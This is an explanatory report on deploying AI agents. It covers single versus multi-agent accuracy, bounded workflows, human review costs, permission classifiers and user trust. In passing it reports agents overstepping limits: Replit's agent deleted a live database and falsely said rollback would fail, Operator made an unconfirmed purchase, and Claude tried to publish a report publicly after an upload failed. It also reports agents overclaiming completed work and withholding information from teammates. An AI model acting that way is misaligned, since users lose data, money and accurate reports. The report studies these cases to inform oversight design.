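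Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that town's population. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while it works out an answer. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and a team of agents with different roles averaged 42.3%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. Once the limit allowed useful reasoning, a single agent did at least as well on average as the teams and used fewer tokens.

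With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models, the single agent and the team failed on different questions. The single agent alone was right on 124 of the 1,175 questions, and the team alone was right on 72. The team explored about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final reply.

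The researchers also damaged the text to see when the ranking would change. When they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, a team of agents working in sequence did better. Adding irrelevant sentences never reversed the ranking. This kind of damage is artificial, but agents on long jobs do have trouble using all the information they are given, and the argument for a single agent depends on how serious that trouble is.

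### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen offer a way to calculate when dividing a job among agents helps. An agent working alone carries the whole history of the job and makes more mistakes as that history grows, which they call the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids this tax but starts from a summary, and whatever the summary leaves out is the handoff tax. Dividing the job helps when it saves more in attention tax than it adds in handoff tax.

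Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each step has a cost, g, equal to minus the natural logarithm of its chance of success. Costs are convenient because they add up, and the chance of completing the whole ledger correctly is e to the power of minus the total. The example uses these numbers, which Anchan and Sen chose to be plausible rather than measured:

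- The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400.
- A step with c tokens of history costs g = 0.002 + 0.000005c.
- A summary takes 300 tokens, and each handoff costs a further 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

An agent working alone has 1,400 tokens to read at the first step and fails about 0.9% of the time. At the hundredth step, it has 41,000 tokens to read and fails about 19% of the time. Its cumulative hazard over L steps is H = 0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1), and its chance of producing a correct ledger is e^(−H). For ten steps, H is 0.18 and the chance is 83.5%. For a hundred steps, H is 10.8 and the chance is 0.002%.

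If a fresh agent takes over after every five steps, the first agent's steps add up to 0.065. Each later agent also has to read the summary, which raises its total to 0.0725, and the handoff raises it to 0.0925. Ten steps need two agents, for a combined total of 0.1575. A hundred steps need twenty agents, for a combined total of 0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225. The table gives the resulting chances of success, along with those for a fresh agent at every step.

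| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent every five steps | Fresh agent every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 85.4% | 75.3% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 71.0% | 55.5% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 40.8% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16.2% | 4.8% |

The choice between one agent and two hardly matters for ten transactions, but one agent is almost certain to fail on a hundred. Too many handoffs also hurt. In this example, the best interval between handoffs for a long ledger is about four or five steps, given by the square root of 2h/(λk), where h is the penalty per handoff, λ is the added penalty per token and k is the number of tokens each step adds.

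If a long history does no harm, splitting the work among agents lowers accuracy instead of raising it. If every step failed as rarely as the first, one agent would get a hundred-transaction ledger right 41% of the time, compared with 28% for agents handling five steps each, because the handoffs would add errors without preventing any. Tran and Kiela describe this case. The two papers share the same logic but differ on how well models use a long history.

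### What happened with real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to keep an exact running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and temporary holds. Fresh agents took over every five transactions and received a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by ID number, so the agent had to find the amount in its history or its predecessor's note. They ran each approach on 100 ledgers at each length.

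| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, fresh agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The attention tax was much steeper than in the invented example. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when it had fewer than 2,000 tokens of history, and 71% when it had more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff tax to predict how often each approach would get every transaction right, leaving out percentage fees. The observed rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions.

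Nobody has checked the prediction that fresh agents would start to do better at ten transactions, because the shortest ledger tested had 20. The estimate of the handoff tax was so uncertain that the true value could be zero, and the researchers chose their method of analysis after the runs were complete. All the results come from one small model. A stronger one would probably handle a longer history before fresh agents became useful, and might not need them for a ledger of 20 transactions.

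The attention tax also depends on what counts as a mistake. In an earlier trial with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers stayed close to 5%, but with the longest text, about a quarter of the model's replies left out the answer line that its instructions required. Most of those replies still contained the right number, which a person would have found but a program looking for the answer line would have missed.

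The benefit in the ledger test came from starting with a short history, which doesn't strictly require a second agent. A single agent could write itself a note, clear its history and carry on, but it would lose information just as agents do when they hand work to each other. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction not to act when it condensed her session, with no other agent involved.

A note that contains everything the next step needs can bring the handoff tax close to zero. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues in which agents solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, in a million steps without an error. Each agent made one move and passed on the exact position of every disk, and several agents voted on each move. Few everyday jobs can be written down so completely. A note about a customer's complaint, for example, probably leaves something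 out.

### When is a team worth it?

The case for a team is strongest when a long job divides naturally into parts that the model can handle. Anchan and Sen describe a task from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that requires following several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. An expert-designed team with separate agents for each investor raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost only about 16% more than self-consistency. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost.

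The same expert design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because the model also failed on the short parts. GPT-5's gain may not come entirely from dividing the work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes it as a comparison with unmatched tools. If so, some of the team's advantage came from tools that a single agent could also have used.

A travel office could apply the same reasoning. Changing a flight is a short job in which each step depends on the one before, so a second agent would mostly add messages. Comparing reviews of 40 hotels is easy to divide because each hotel's reviews can be read separately. Planning a whole holiday falls in between, since separate agents can search for each part, but only after someone has fixed the dates. Programming can be harder to divide than it looks. Stanford HAI reports that two coding agents working together did worse than one alone.

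If one agent can see all the information, it is usually better to use that agent alone than to divide the information among several. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents a four-way choice, with some clues shared by all of them and others private to each. The shared clues pointed to the wrong answer. The agents were right 7.7% of the time when they voted and 18.2% after a debate, both worse than the 25% expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

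Sometimes information has to stay divided between agents, for example because two departments can't open each other's files. The team then needs explicit rules about what its agents must share, even if it uses a stronger model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. Teams using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini. Several capable models withheld information although they had been told to maximise the group's revenue. Explicit rules for cooperation roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled with the task, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information.

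Teams also take more turns. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent averaged 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own work. Their results are less clear-cut, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. A larger budget would ease the problem, but a fair comparison would give the single agent a larger budget too.

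These studies mainly measured average success and did not check whether a team gives the same result twice, so it is harder to say how much less predictable a team is than a single agent. An office that needs dependable results would have to run the same tasks several times with both, and should repeat the test after changing models. On the financial tasks, centralised teams raised the success rate from 28% to 74% for Google's models, but only from 46.5% to 79% for OpenAI's. If the next model can do most of the work alone, a team may no longer be worth using.

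## How do organisations get dependable work from unreliable agents?

Organisations get dependable work from agents mainly by restricting what the agents can do and having people check the results. The most detailed account is Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users and surveyed people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 of 306 valid responses that described systems in full use or in a pilot.

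### Short runs, fixed steps and human checkers

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set out the sequence of steps in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but cannot change the order. Many of these systems would count as workflows under the stricter definition of an agent in Anthropic's guide for developers.

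People checked the output of 74% of the systems, and another model judged the output of 52%. The paper says these teams depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% figure doesn't show which method they relied on most. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark. They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the results. A benchmark can take months to build, and some mistakes are discovered late. The insurance team, for example, may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

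Pan and colleagues report that reliability was the main development challenge. They base this on the 38% of respondents who ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes speed and the ability to serve more users. Every survey question was optional, so the percentages come from small groups of 60 people for the question about steps, 31 for the one about checking and 29 for the one about challenges.

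The sample is also skewed towards successes. The researchers found interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events, and left abandoned projects out of the main analysis, so the study cannot show whether failed projects used short runs and fixed steps just as often. Agents took more steps when the researchers included prototypes and research systems. The interviewed teams said they had tightened the limits deliberately, but some designs with long runs may never have reached users. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed rates for the whole industry.

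A much larger survey suggests the caution extends beyond the researchers' contacts. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 US businesses. Among firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help workers with existing tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. The survey covered every kind of AI and only about 10% of businesses responded, so it can't confirm the figures for agents.

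### Which failure each limit contains

A fixed workflow keeps the plan the same between runs, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within a step or flaws in the plan itself. A cap on the number of steps limits how far errors can compound and how large a bill a malfunctioning agent can run up.

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and proposes repairs, which an engineer carries out. Such an agent can still misdiagnose a fault, but it can't delete a live database as Replit's agent did.

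Three teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, away from the live system. For example, an agent that moves code to a newer software version works in a copy of the real system, and its changes go live only after they pass automatic tests. This limits the damage from a bad change if the copy resembles the original and the tests check the right things.

Another team wrote a layer of software between the agent and the company's tools. The agent can call only the functions in that layer, so it can't send arbitrary commands to the tools. A different team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, which should stop it from revealing files the employee may not open. The team said this was still difficult, because the agent could get around the restriction when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

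Rule-based checks catch errors that a program can recognise, such as code that fails a test or a refund larger than the price paid, before those errors take effect. The checks should examine the work itself, not the agent's account of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests in which one model submitted work on every run but solved the problem in only 44% of them. Jarmak also stresses that a check must be able to block an action, since an agent can carry on after a warning, and that backups should be kept where the agent cannot reach them.

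Many teams release an agent to their own staff first, and 52% of the surveyed systems mainly served employees. Starting with staff limits the harm from failures nobody thought to test for, because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague, whereas a customer may act on it, for example by buying a plane ticket. But staff don't ask the same questions as customers. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey in which 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI before release had seen an agent or feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year.

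### A refund agent with and without limits

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. With the fewest restrictions, the agent gets the customer's message, the refund rules and a tool that can pay any amount to any card. If it is wrong on 5% of requests, it makes 50 mistakes a day, and nothing outside the model limits their size. It could misplace a decimal point, or pay twice because the first payment timed out.

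A bounded version might work like this:

1. Software finds the order from the customer's login, so the agent cannot open anyone else's.
2. The agent reads the message and investigates with read-only tools, in whatever order it likes.
3. It proposes an amount and picks a reason from a fixed list.
4. Ordinary code checks that the order is recent enough, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount does not exceed the price.
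5. If the request passes and the amount is $50 or less, the code pays the original card. Everything else goes to a clerk, including every refusal.

For the first month, the shop's clerks use the agent only for suggestions.

If 700 requests a day qualify for automatic payment and the agent is wrong on 3% of them, it makes 21 wrong payments, which cost at most $1,050. The other 300 requests take a clerk four minutes each, or 20 hours of work a day.

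By bounding the agent, the shop has given up some useful abilities. A customer with an obvious claim for a $400 coat has to wait for a clerk, and so does one whose original card has expired. The bounded agent also can't offer a replacement and a small discount, as the free agent could have, even when that might suit both sides better than a refund.

Step 2 leaves the agent some freedom to handle situations the developers didn't foresee. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) quotes a warning from Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft that overly scripted workflows can prevent this. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud to people, but does not prescribe every step an agent takes. The shop can likewise let its agent work out why a parcel is missing while keeping control of the payment.

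### What human review costs

The value of the clerks' 20 hours depends on whether they see the right cases. If people review a share r of the cases, the whole system's success rate is:

(1 − r) × a + r × h

Here a is the agent's accuracy on the cases nobody reviews, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, and reviewers check 20 cases and get 95% of those right. If the agent's confidence identifies exactly the 20 cases it got wrong, 99 cases end up correct. If its confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, 83 do, with the same amount of review.

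*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how much human review 16 agent systems would need to reach a target accuracy on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed soon after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a clinician would take over the cases with low confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. A hospital with 10,000 cases would therefore have 960 fewer to review with Sonnet 5, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

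That is a lot of review for a gain of three or four points. It is partly because the method requires statistical confidence that a system meets the target, so the system's average has to be above the target. The results also depend on how often the reviewers are assumed to be right.

Figures like these support the objection that tight limits waste what models can do and shift the burden to human reviewers. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that developers who run many agents run out of attention, and that oversight can then become "human-in-the-loop theater". The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a global survey in *An eye on AI in financial services*, similarly reports that "traditional manual oversight" is poorly suited to the technology, because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

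The objection is convincing against having people review everything, but weaker against limiting what an agent is allowed to do, because a $50 cap or a read-only tool takes up nobody's time once it is in place. Agents with such limits can also save a lot of work. Teams that had built agents told Pan and colleagues that even agents taking several minutes were ten times faster than people, though these were the teams' own estimates.

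An organisation can recover some of the lost capability by loosening limits gradually. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time. If clerks checked about 300 refunds between $50 and $100 and found no mistakes, that would be enough to suggest 99% accuracy, and the shop could raise its cap to $100. The refund checks would not show how reliably the agent cancels orders, so they would not justify letting it do that too.

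### Have the limits loosened as models improved?

Nobody has repeated Pan and colleagues' questions with newer models, and other surveys report different levels of autonomy. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) found that only 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The surveys are hard to compare because an agent can have some autonomy and still need approval for anything important.

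VentureBeat's surveys of organisations with autonomous agents suggest that some limits on agents have tightened. Plumb reports that in July 2026, 75% of these organisations let agents make some changes to live software without human review or were working towards it, but in August only 56% did. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Such a large shift in one month is probably due in part to who answered, because each survey drew a separate group of volunteers and the August one had only 140 people. But the fall also appeared when only senior buyers were counted, so it may be partly real.

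Individual companies still keep people in charge of important decisions. Lorica describes how DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while staff are responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations of the electrical grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from the companies or their suppliers. The evidence suggests that organisations are using more agents, but not that they have generally stopped requiring approval for costly actions.

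### Why a better model can break a working system

One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models running alongside new ones because its prompts, tests and scaffold relied on the old models' behaviour. *AI Assurance* (2026) compares a prompt to a specification that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following an instruction more strictly. A single customer question may pass through several prompts, and the team has to test each one again when the model changes.

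In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points between models and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. On 300 tests of following instructions, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. About 34 tests became reliably better, but about 25 became reliably worse.

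The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on those tests by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were ignored. Software that expects an exact format could still reject answers with those differences. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

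Staying with an old model also has drawbacks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgments wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgments wrong. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, reports that providers force teams using commercial models to switch roughly every 12 months. Running both the old and new models for a while gives a team time to adapt its prompts and find out which tasks got worse.

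### How many projects do organisations abandon?

There is no trustworthy failure rate for AI agent projects, partly because surveys count different things. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after release. *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) is a press release from SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its own AI trials never reached widespread use, according to Lorica. A company could withdraw one agent, abandon another project and fail to expand most of its trials, and still have several agents working well.

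The reasons for abandoning AI projects are better documented. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studied 91 publicly reported cases and 17 from a survey of practitioners, covering AI systems of all kinds. Ethical concerns such as bias and privacy played a part in 81 of the public cases, most of which involved systems already in use. Ethical concerns came up in only three of the practitioners' cases, while development problems such as poor data or inadequate performance came up in 14. Five of the practitioners' 17 projects went ahead even though the practitioner thought the organisation should have stopped.

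Chappidi and Singh point out that abandoning a system can be the right decision. New York City's removal of its chatbot is an example.

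## How much control can users keep, and does it help them?

Users can set limits on an agent before it starts, step in while it works, and undo some of its actions afterwards. These controls work best when software enforces them, or when they give the agent information that only the user has. Asking people to approve each action is much less effective, because they miss most of the dangerous ones.

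### Permissions, spending limits and plans

Permissions set which actions an agent may take without asking. Claude Code can run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files. In manual mode, it asks the user before it acts, and the user can approve one command or write a rule that allows every command of the same kind.

Such rules are often broader than they look. Someone tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts Python, but a Python program can also delete a folder or upload it to a website. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of the rules covered a whole programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission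 checks switched off.

A spending limit is harder to weaken by accident if the bank or card company enforces it. A card with a $25 limit would have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg purchase, whether or not the agent asked for confirmation. It wouldn't have stopped a $20 purchase of the wrong item, or three such purchases in a row unless the limit applied to the total.

Users can also ask to see a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. One likely reason is that a plan is easier to compare with what the person wanted. For example, a programmer who asked for a small repair can see that the agent plans to rewrite three files. However, people also reject plans because they have changed their minds, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

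Approving a plan gives users little protection against what the system does when the plan fails. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked this, but a person who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect the attempt.

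### Watching and interrupting

Users can follow Claude Code's steps as it works, stop it and redirect it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' oversight changes with experience. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns.

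Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for problems. That is plausible, but users who approve each action can refuse one instead of interrupting, so part of the rise in interruptions could come from people no longer having that option. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more relaxed about it from the beginning.

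According to the study, people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true of the average task, but a user with one live database and no recent backup still has good reason to be more cautious.

Interrupting an agent works only if somebody notices the problem in time and can reach the controls. Fowler had left his computer when Operator bought the eggs, and Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone. Some companies now run agents unattended. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning.

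### Logs and undo

A log of an agent's actions doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, but reading it helps the user find them and work out what to repair. The log is better evidence than the agent's own summary, which can be misleading, as some reports in OverclaimBench were.

Undo works particularly well in programming because version-control software keeps earlier copies of the code. Git, the most widely used of these programs, can restore any version a programmer has saved in it, but it also has a command that throws away unsaved changes. Before Claude Code runs such a command in its automatic mode, the software that checks its actions now looks for unsaved work that would be lost.

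Undo is much less dependable outside the user's own files. Anthropic graded the harm that agents had done on a scale from 0 to 10. It gave 0 to a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, which a backup can restore, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code, which can't be undone.

Users also need to find out, without relying on the agent, what they can undo. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered his database only because he tried one anyway.

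### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

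The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They refused six commands that it had allowed, which would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. They overlooked most of what the check missed, refusing only 5% of those commands, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

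Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Shell commands are hard to read, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. People would probably take more care with their own work. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Still, if people working on their own files rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would approve more than half of them.

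Evidence from ordinary use is less clear. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

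### Letting software do the approving

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its personal and team plans. In October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. When Claude wants to take an action in this mode, the following happens:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. It ignores any that are broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule permitting all Python commands.
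2. A classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, looks for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
3. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another way or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.

Automatic mode always blocks some actions, such as sending passwords to an outside site. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

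Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature. According to Cursor's *Auto review*, its classifier checks only the actions that need judgment, because fixed rules or a sandbox already cover many of the others. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often respond by narrowing the action or using a different tool, so it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

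A classifier can be unreliable too. Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly to find those where its classifier's decision kept changing, then adjusted the classifier to be more consistent. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% result unless reviewers get more time and context than a permission request provides. Time may be scarce, because Anthropic found that teams using automatic mode produced about 25% more code changes, and somebody may have to review each one. The mode may not have caused the whole increase, since busier teams may have adopted it first.

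### Does a feeling of control improve the results?

People accept an imperfect tool much more readily if they can adjust its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well real high-school students had done on a maths test. Participants received nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

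In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest change allowed | Share of people who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
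| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting participants adjust an algorithm's predictions by up to two percentiles increased their willingness to use the algorithm nearly as much as letting them adjust by up to ten, although a change that small can barely correct an error of 17.5 percentiles. Participants typically used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed. In a further study, the option to adjust also raised the share of people willing to use another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

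To separate acceptance from accuracy, the third experiment assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten predictions. People who had to use the model's predictions unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust them. However, they predicted about as accurately as people who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, and significantly more accurately than people who could adjust freely.

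Everyone then chose a method for ten more predictions. The average errors were 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments, which was not a significant difference. The errors were 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more likely to choose it unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12%).

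Control therefore improved the results by getting more people to use a model that was more accurate than their own judgment. Combining these errors with the choices in the first experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own judgment, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, it falls to about 19.5.

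The same effect would be harmful if the tool were worse than the person. A company could add a few token settings to a poor agent and persuade more people to rely on it. The experiments didn't test this. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people may reject a model much less accurate than the one in the experiments.

Larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something important that the model doesn't. Agents often lack such information, and they did better on OSWorld's desktop tasks when the instructions were clearer. Letting users supply a missing detail is therefore likely to improve the result, while letting them make small changes to a finished answer may only make them happier with it.

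### When should an agent ask?

Every question an agent asks gives the user a chance to prevent a surprise, but it also takes attention. Suppose p is the probability that an action is a mistake, q is the chance that the user catches it when asked, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of answering. The question is worth asking if:

p × q × L > c

Suppose one action in 100 is a mistake and answering a question about an action takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time. If the user catches 90% of mistakes when asked, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $22. That threshold rises to $147 at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, and to $400 at the 5% seen after many requests. An unnecessary question can therefore do harm beyond the time it takes, if it makes the user less careful about the next one.

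Agents can save attention by asking only at certain times:

| When the agent asks | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed points, such as before payment | The user knows when to pay attention, and software can enforce the stop | Anything that goes wrong between the stops |
| When it is uncertain | It can get a missing detail before it acts on a wrong guess | Mistakes it makes confidently |
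| Before irreversible actions | There are few questions, and each concerns something that matters | Harmful actions that look routine, and reversible mistakes that nobody notices |

Having agents ask when they are uncertain would be the most efficient method if they could tell when they were likely to be wrong. Most can't do this well enough yet, as the Princeton team's airline tests showed.

A rule to ask the user before irreversible actions applies regardless of the agent's confidence, but software still has to identify which actions are irreversible. For example, uploading code to a shared store is routine unless the store is public, in which case it leaks the code, so Claude Code's classifier checks the destination before allowing the upload.

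For most errands, it makes sense for an agent to ask about missing details at the start, work without interruption on anything the user can easily undo, and ask for approval before doing anything they can't. Asking for approval is less useful if the request is as hard to read as a shell command. A message such as "Permanently delete 212 emails?" should be easier to judge, but Anthropic's experiment did not test plainer wording.

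### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its own models to fail a task they can't finish within the rules, rather than find a way around them. Under the draft, a model must count any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It must also never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways that people can understand.

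With such a rule, the agent whose upload failed would report that it could not reach the internal drive and let the user decide what to do next. Fewer tasks would get finished, but the user would learn of the failure instead of discovering a leak later. Claude Code's automatic mode instead lets Claude look for another route after a block. This saves the user a question when the new route is safe, but the classifier has to judge every alternative correctly.

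Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft's draft code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well models follow it. Training can penalise only detected breaches, and OpenAI's confirmation rule did not stop Operator from buying the eggs. A stop button or spending limit that works outside the model would protect the user even when the model breaks its code.

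## What makes people keep trusting these tools, or stop?

People often trust an automated tool before they have seen it fail, lose trust when it makes a mistake they didn't expect, and regain it slowly. But many people keep using a tool they distrust. Some also stop checking a tool that has worked well for a long time.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance means handing over the task. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect it. A clerk with 200 refunds to process before lunch may rely on an AI assistant without trusting it.

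Calibrated trust matches what the tool can do. People who trust a tool too much tend to misuse it, which means relying on it when they shouldn't. For example, an employee might submit an expense report without checking the amounts, even though the assistant that filled it in often misreads receipts. Too little trust tends to lead to disuse. Someone might stop using an assistant to translate emails, which it does well, because it once gave them the wrong opening hours for a shop.

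People trusted automation too much or too little before language models existed. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A person's trust in a tool can match its average reliability and still be wrong for each task. Assistant A, from the flight-change example, handles every trip correctly except the 10% that involve two airlines, where it always fails. A clerk who assumes a 90% chance of success on every trip trusts it far too much on two-airline trips and slightly too little on the rest. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that matches what each part of a system can do.

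### People who saw an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people on why people reject forecasts that are better than their own. In the first, 361 participants and a statistical model predicted how well business-school students had done, using the same information from the students' applications.

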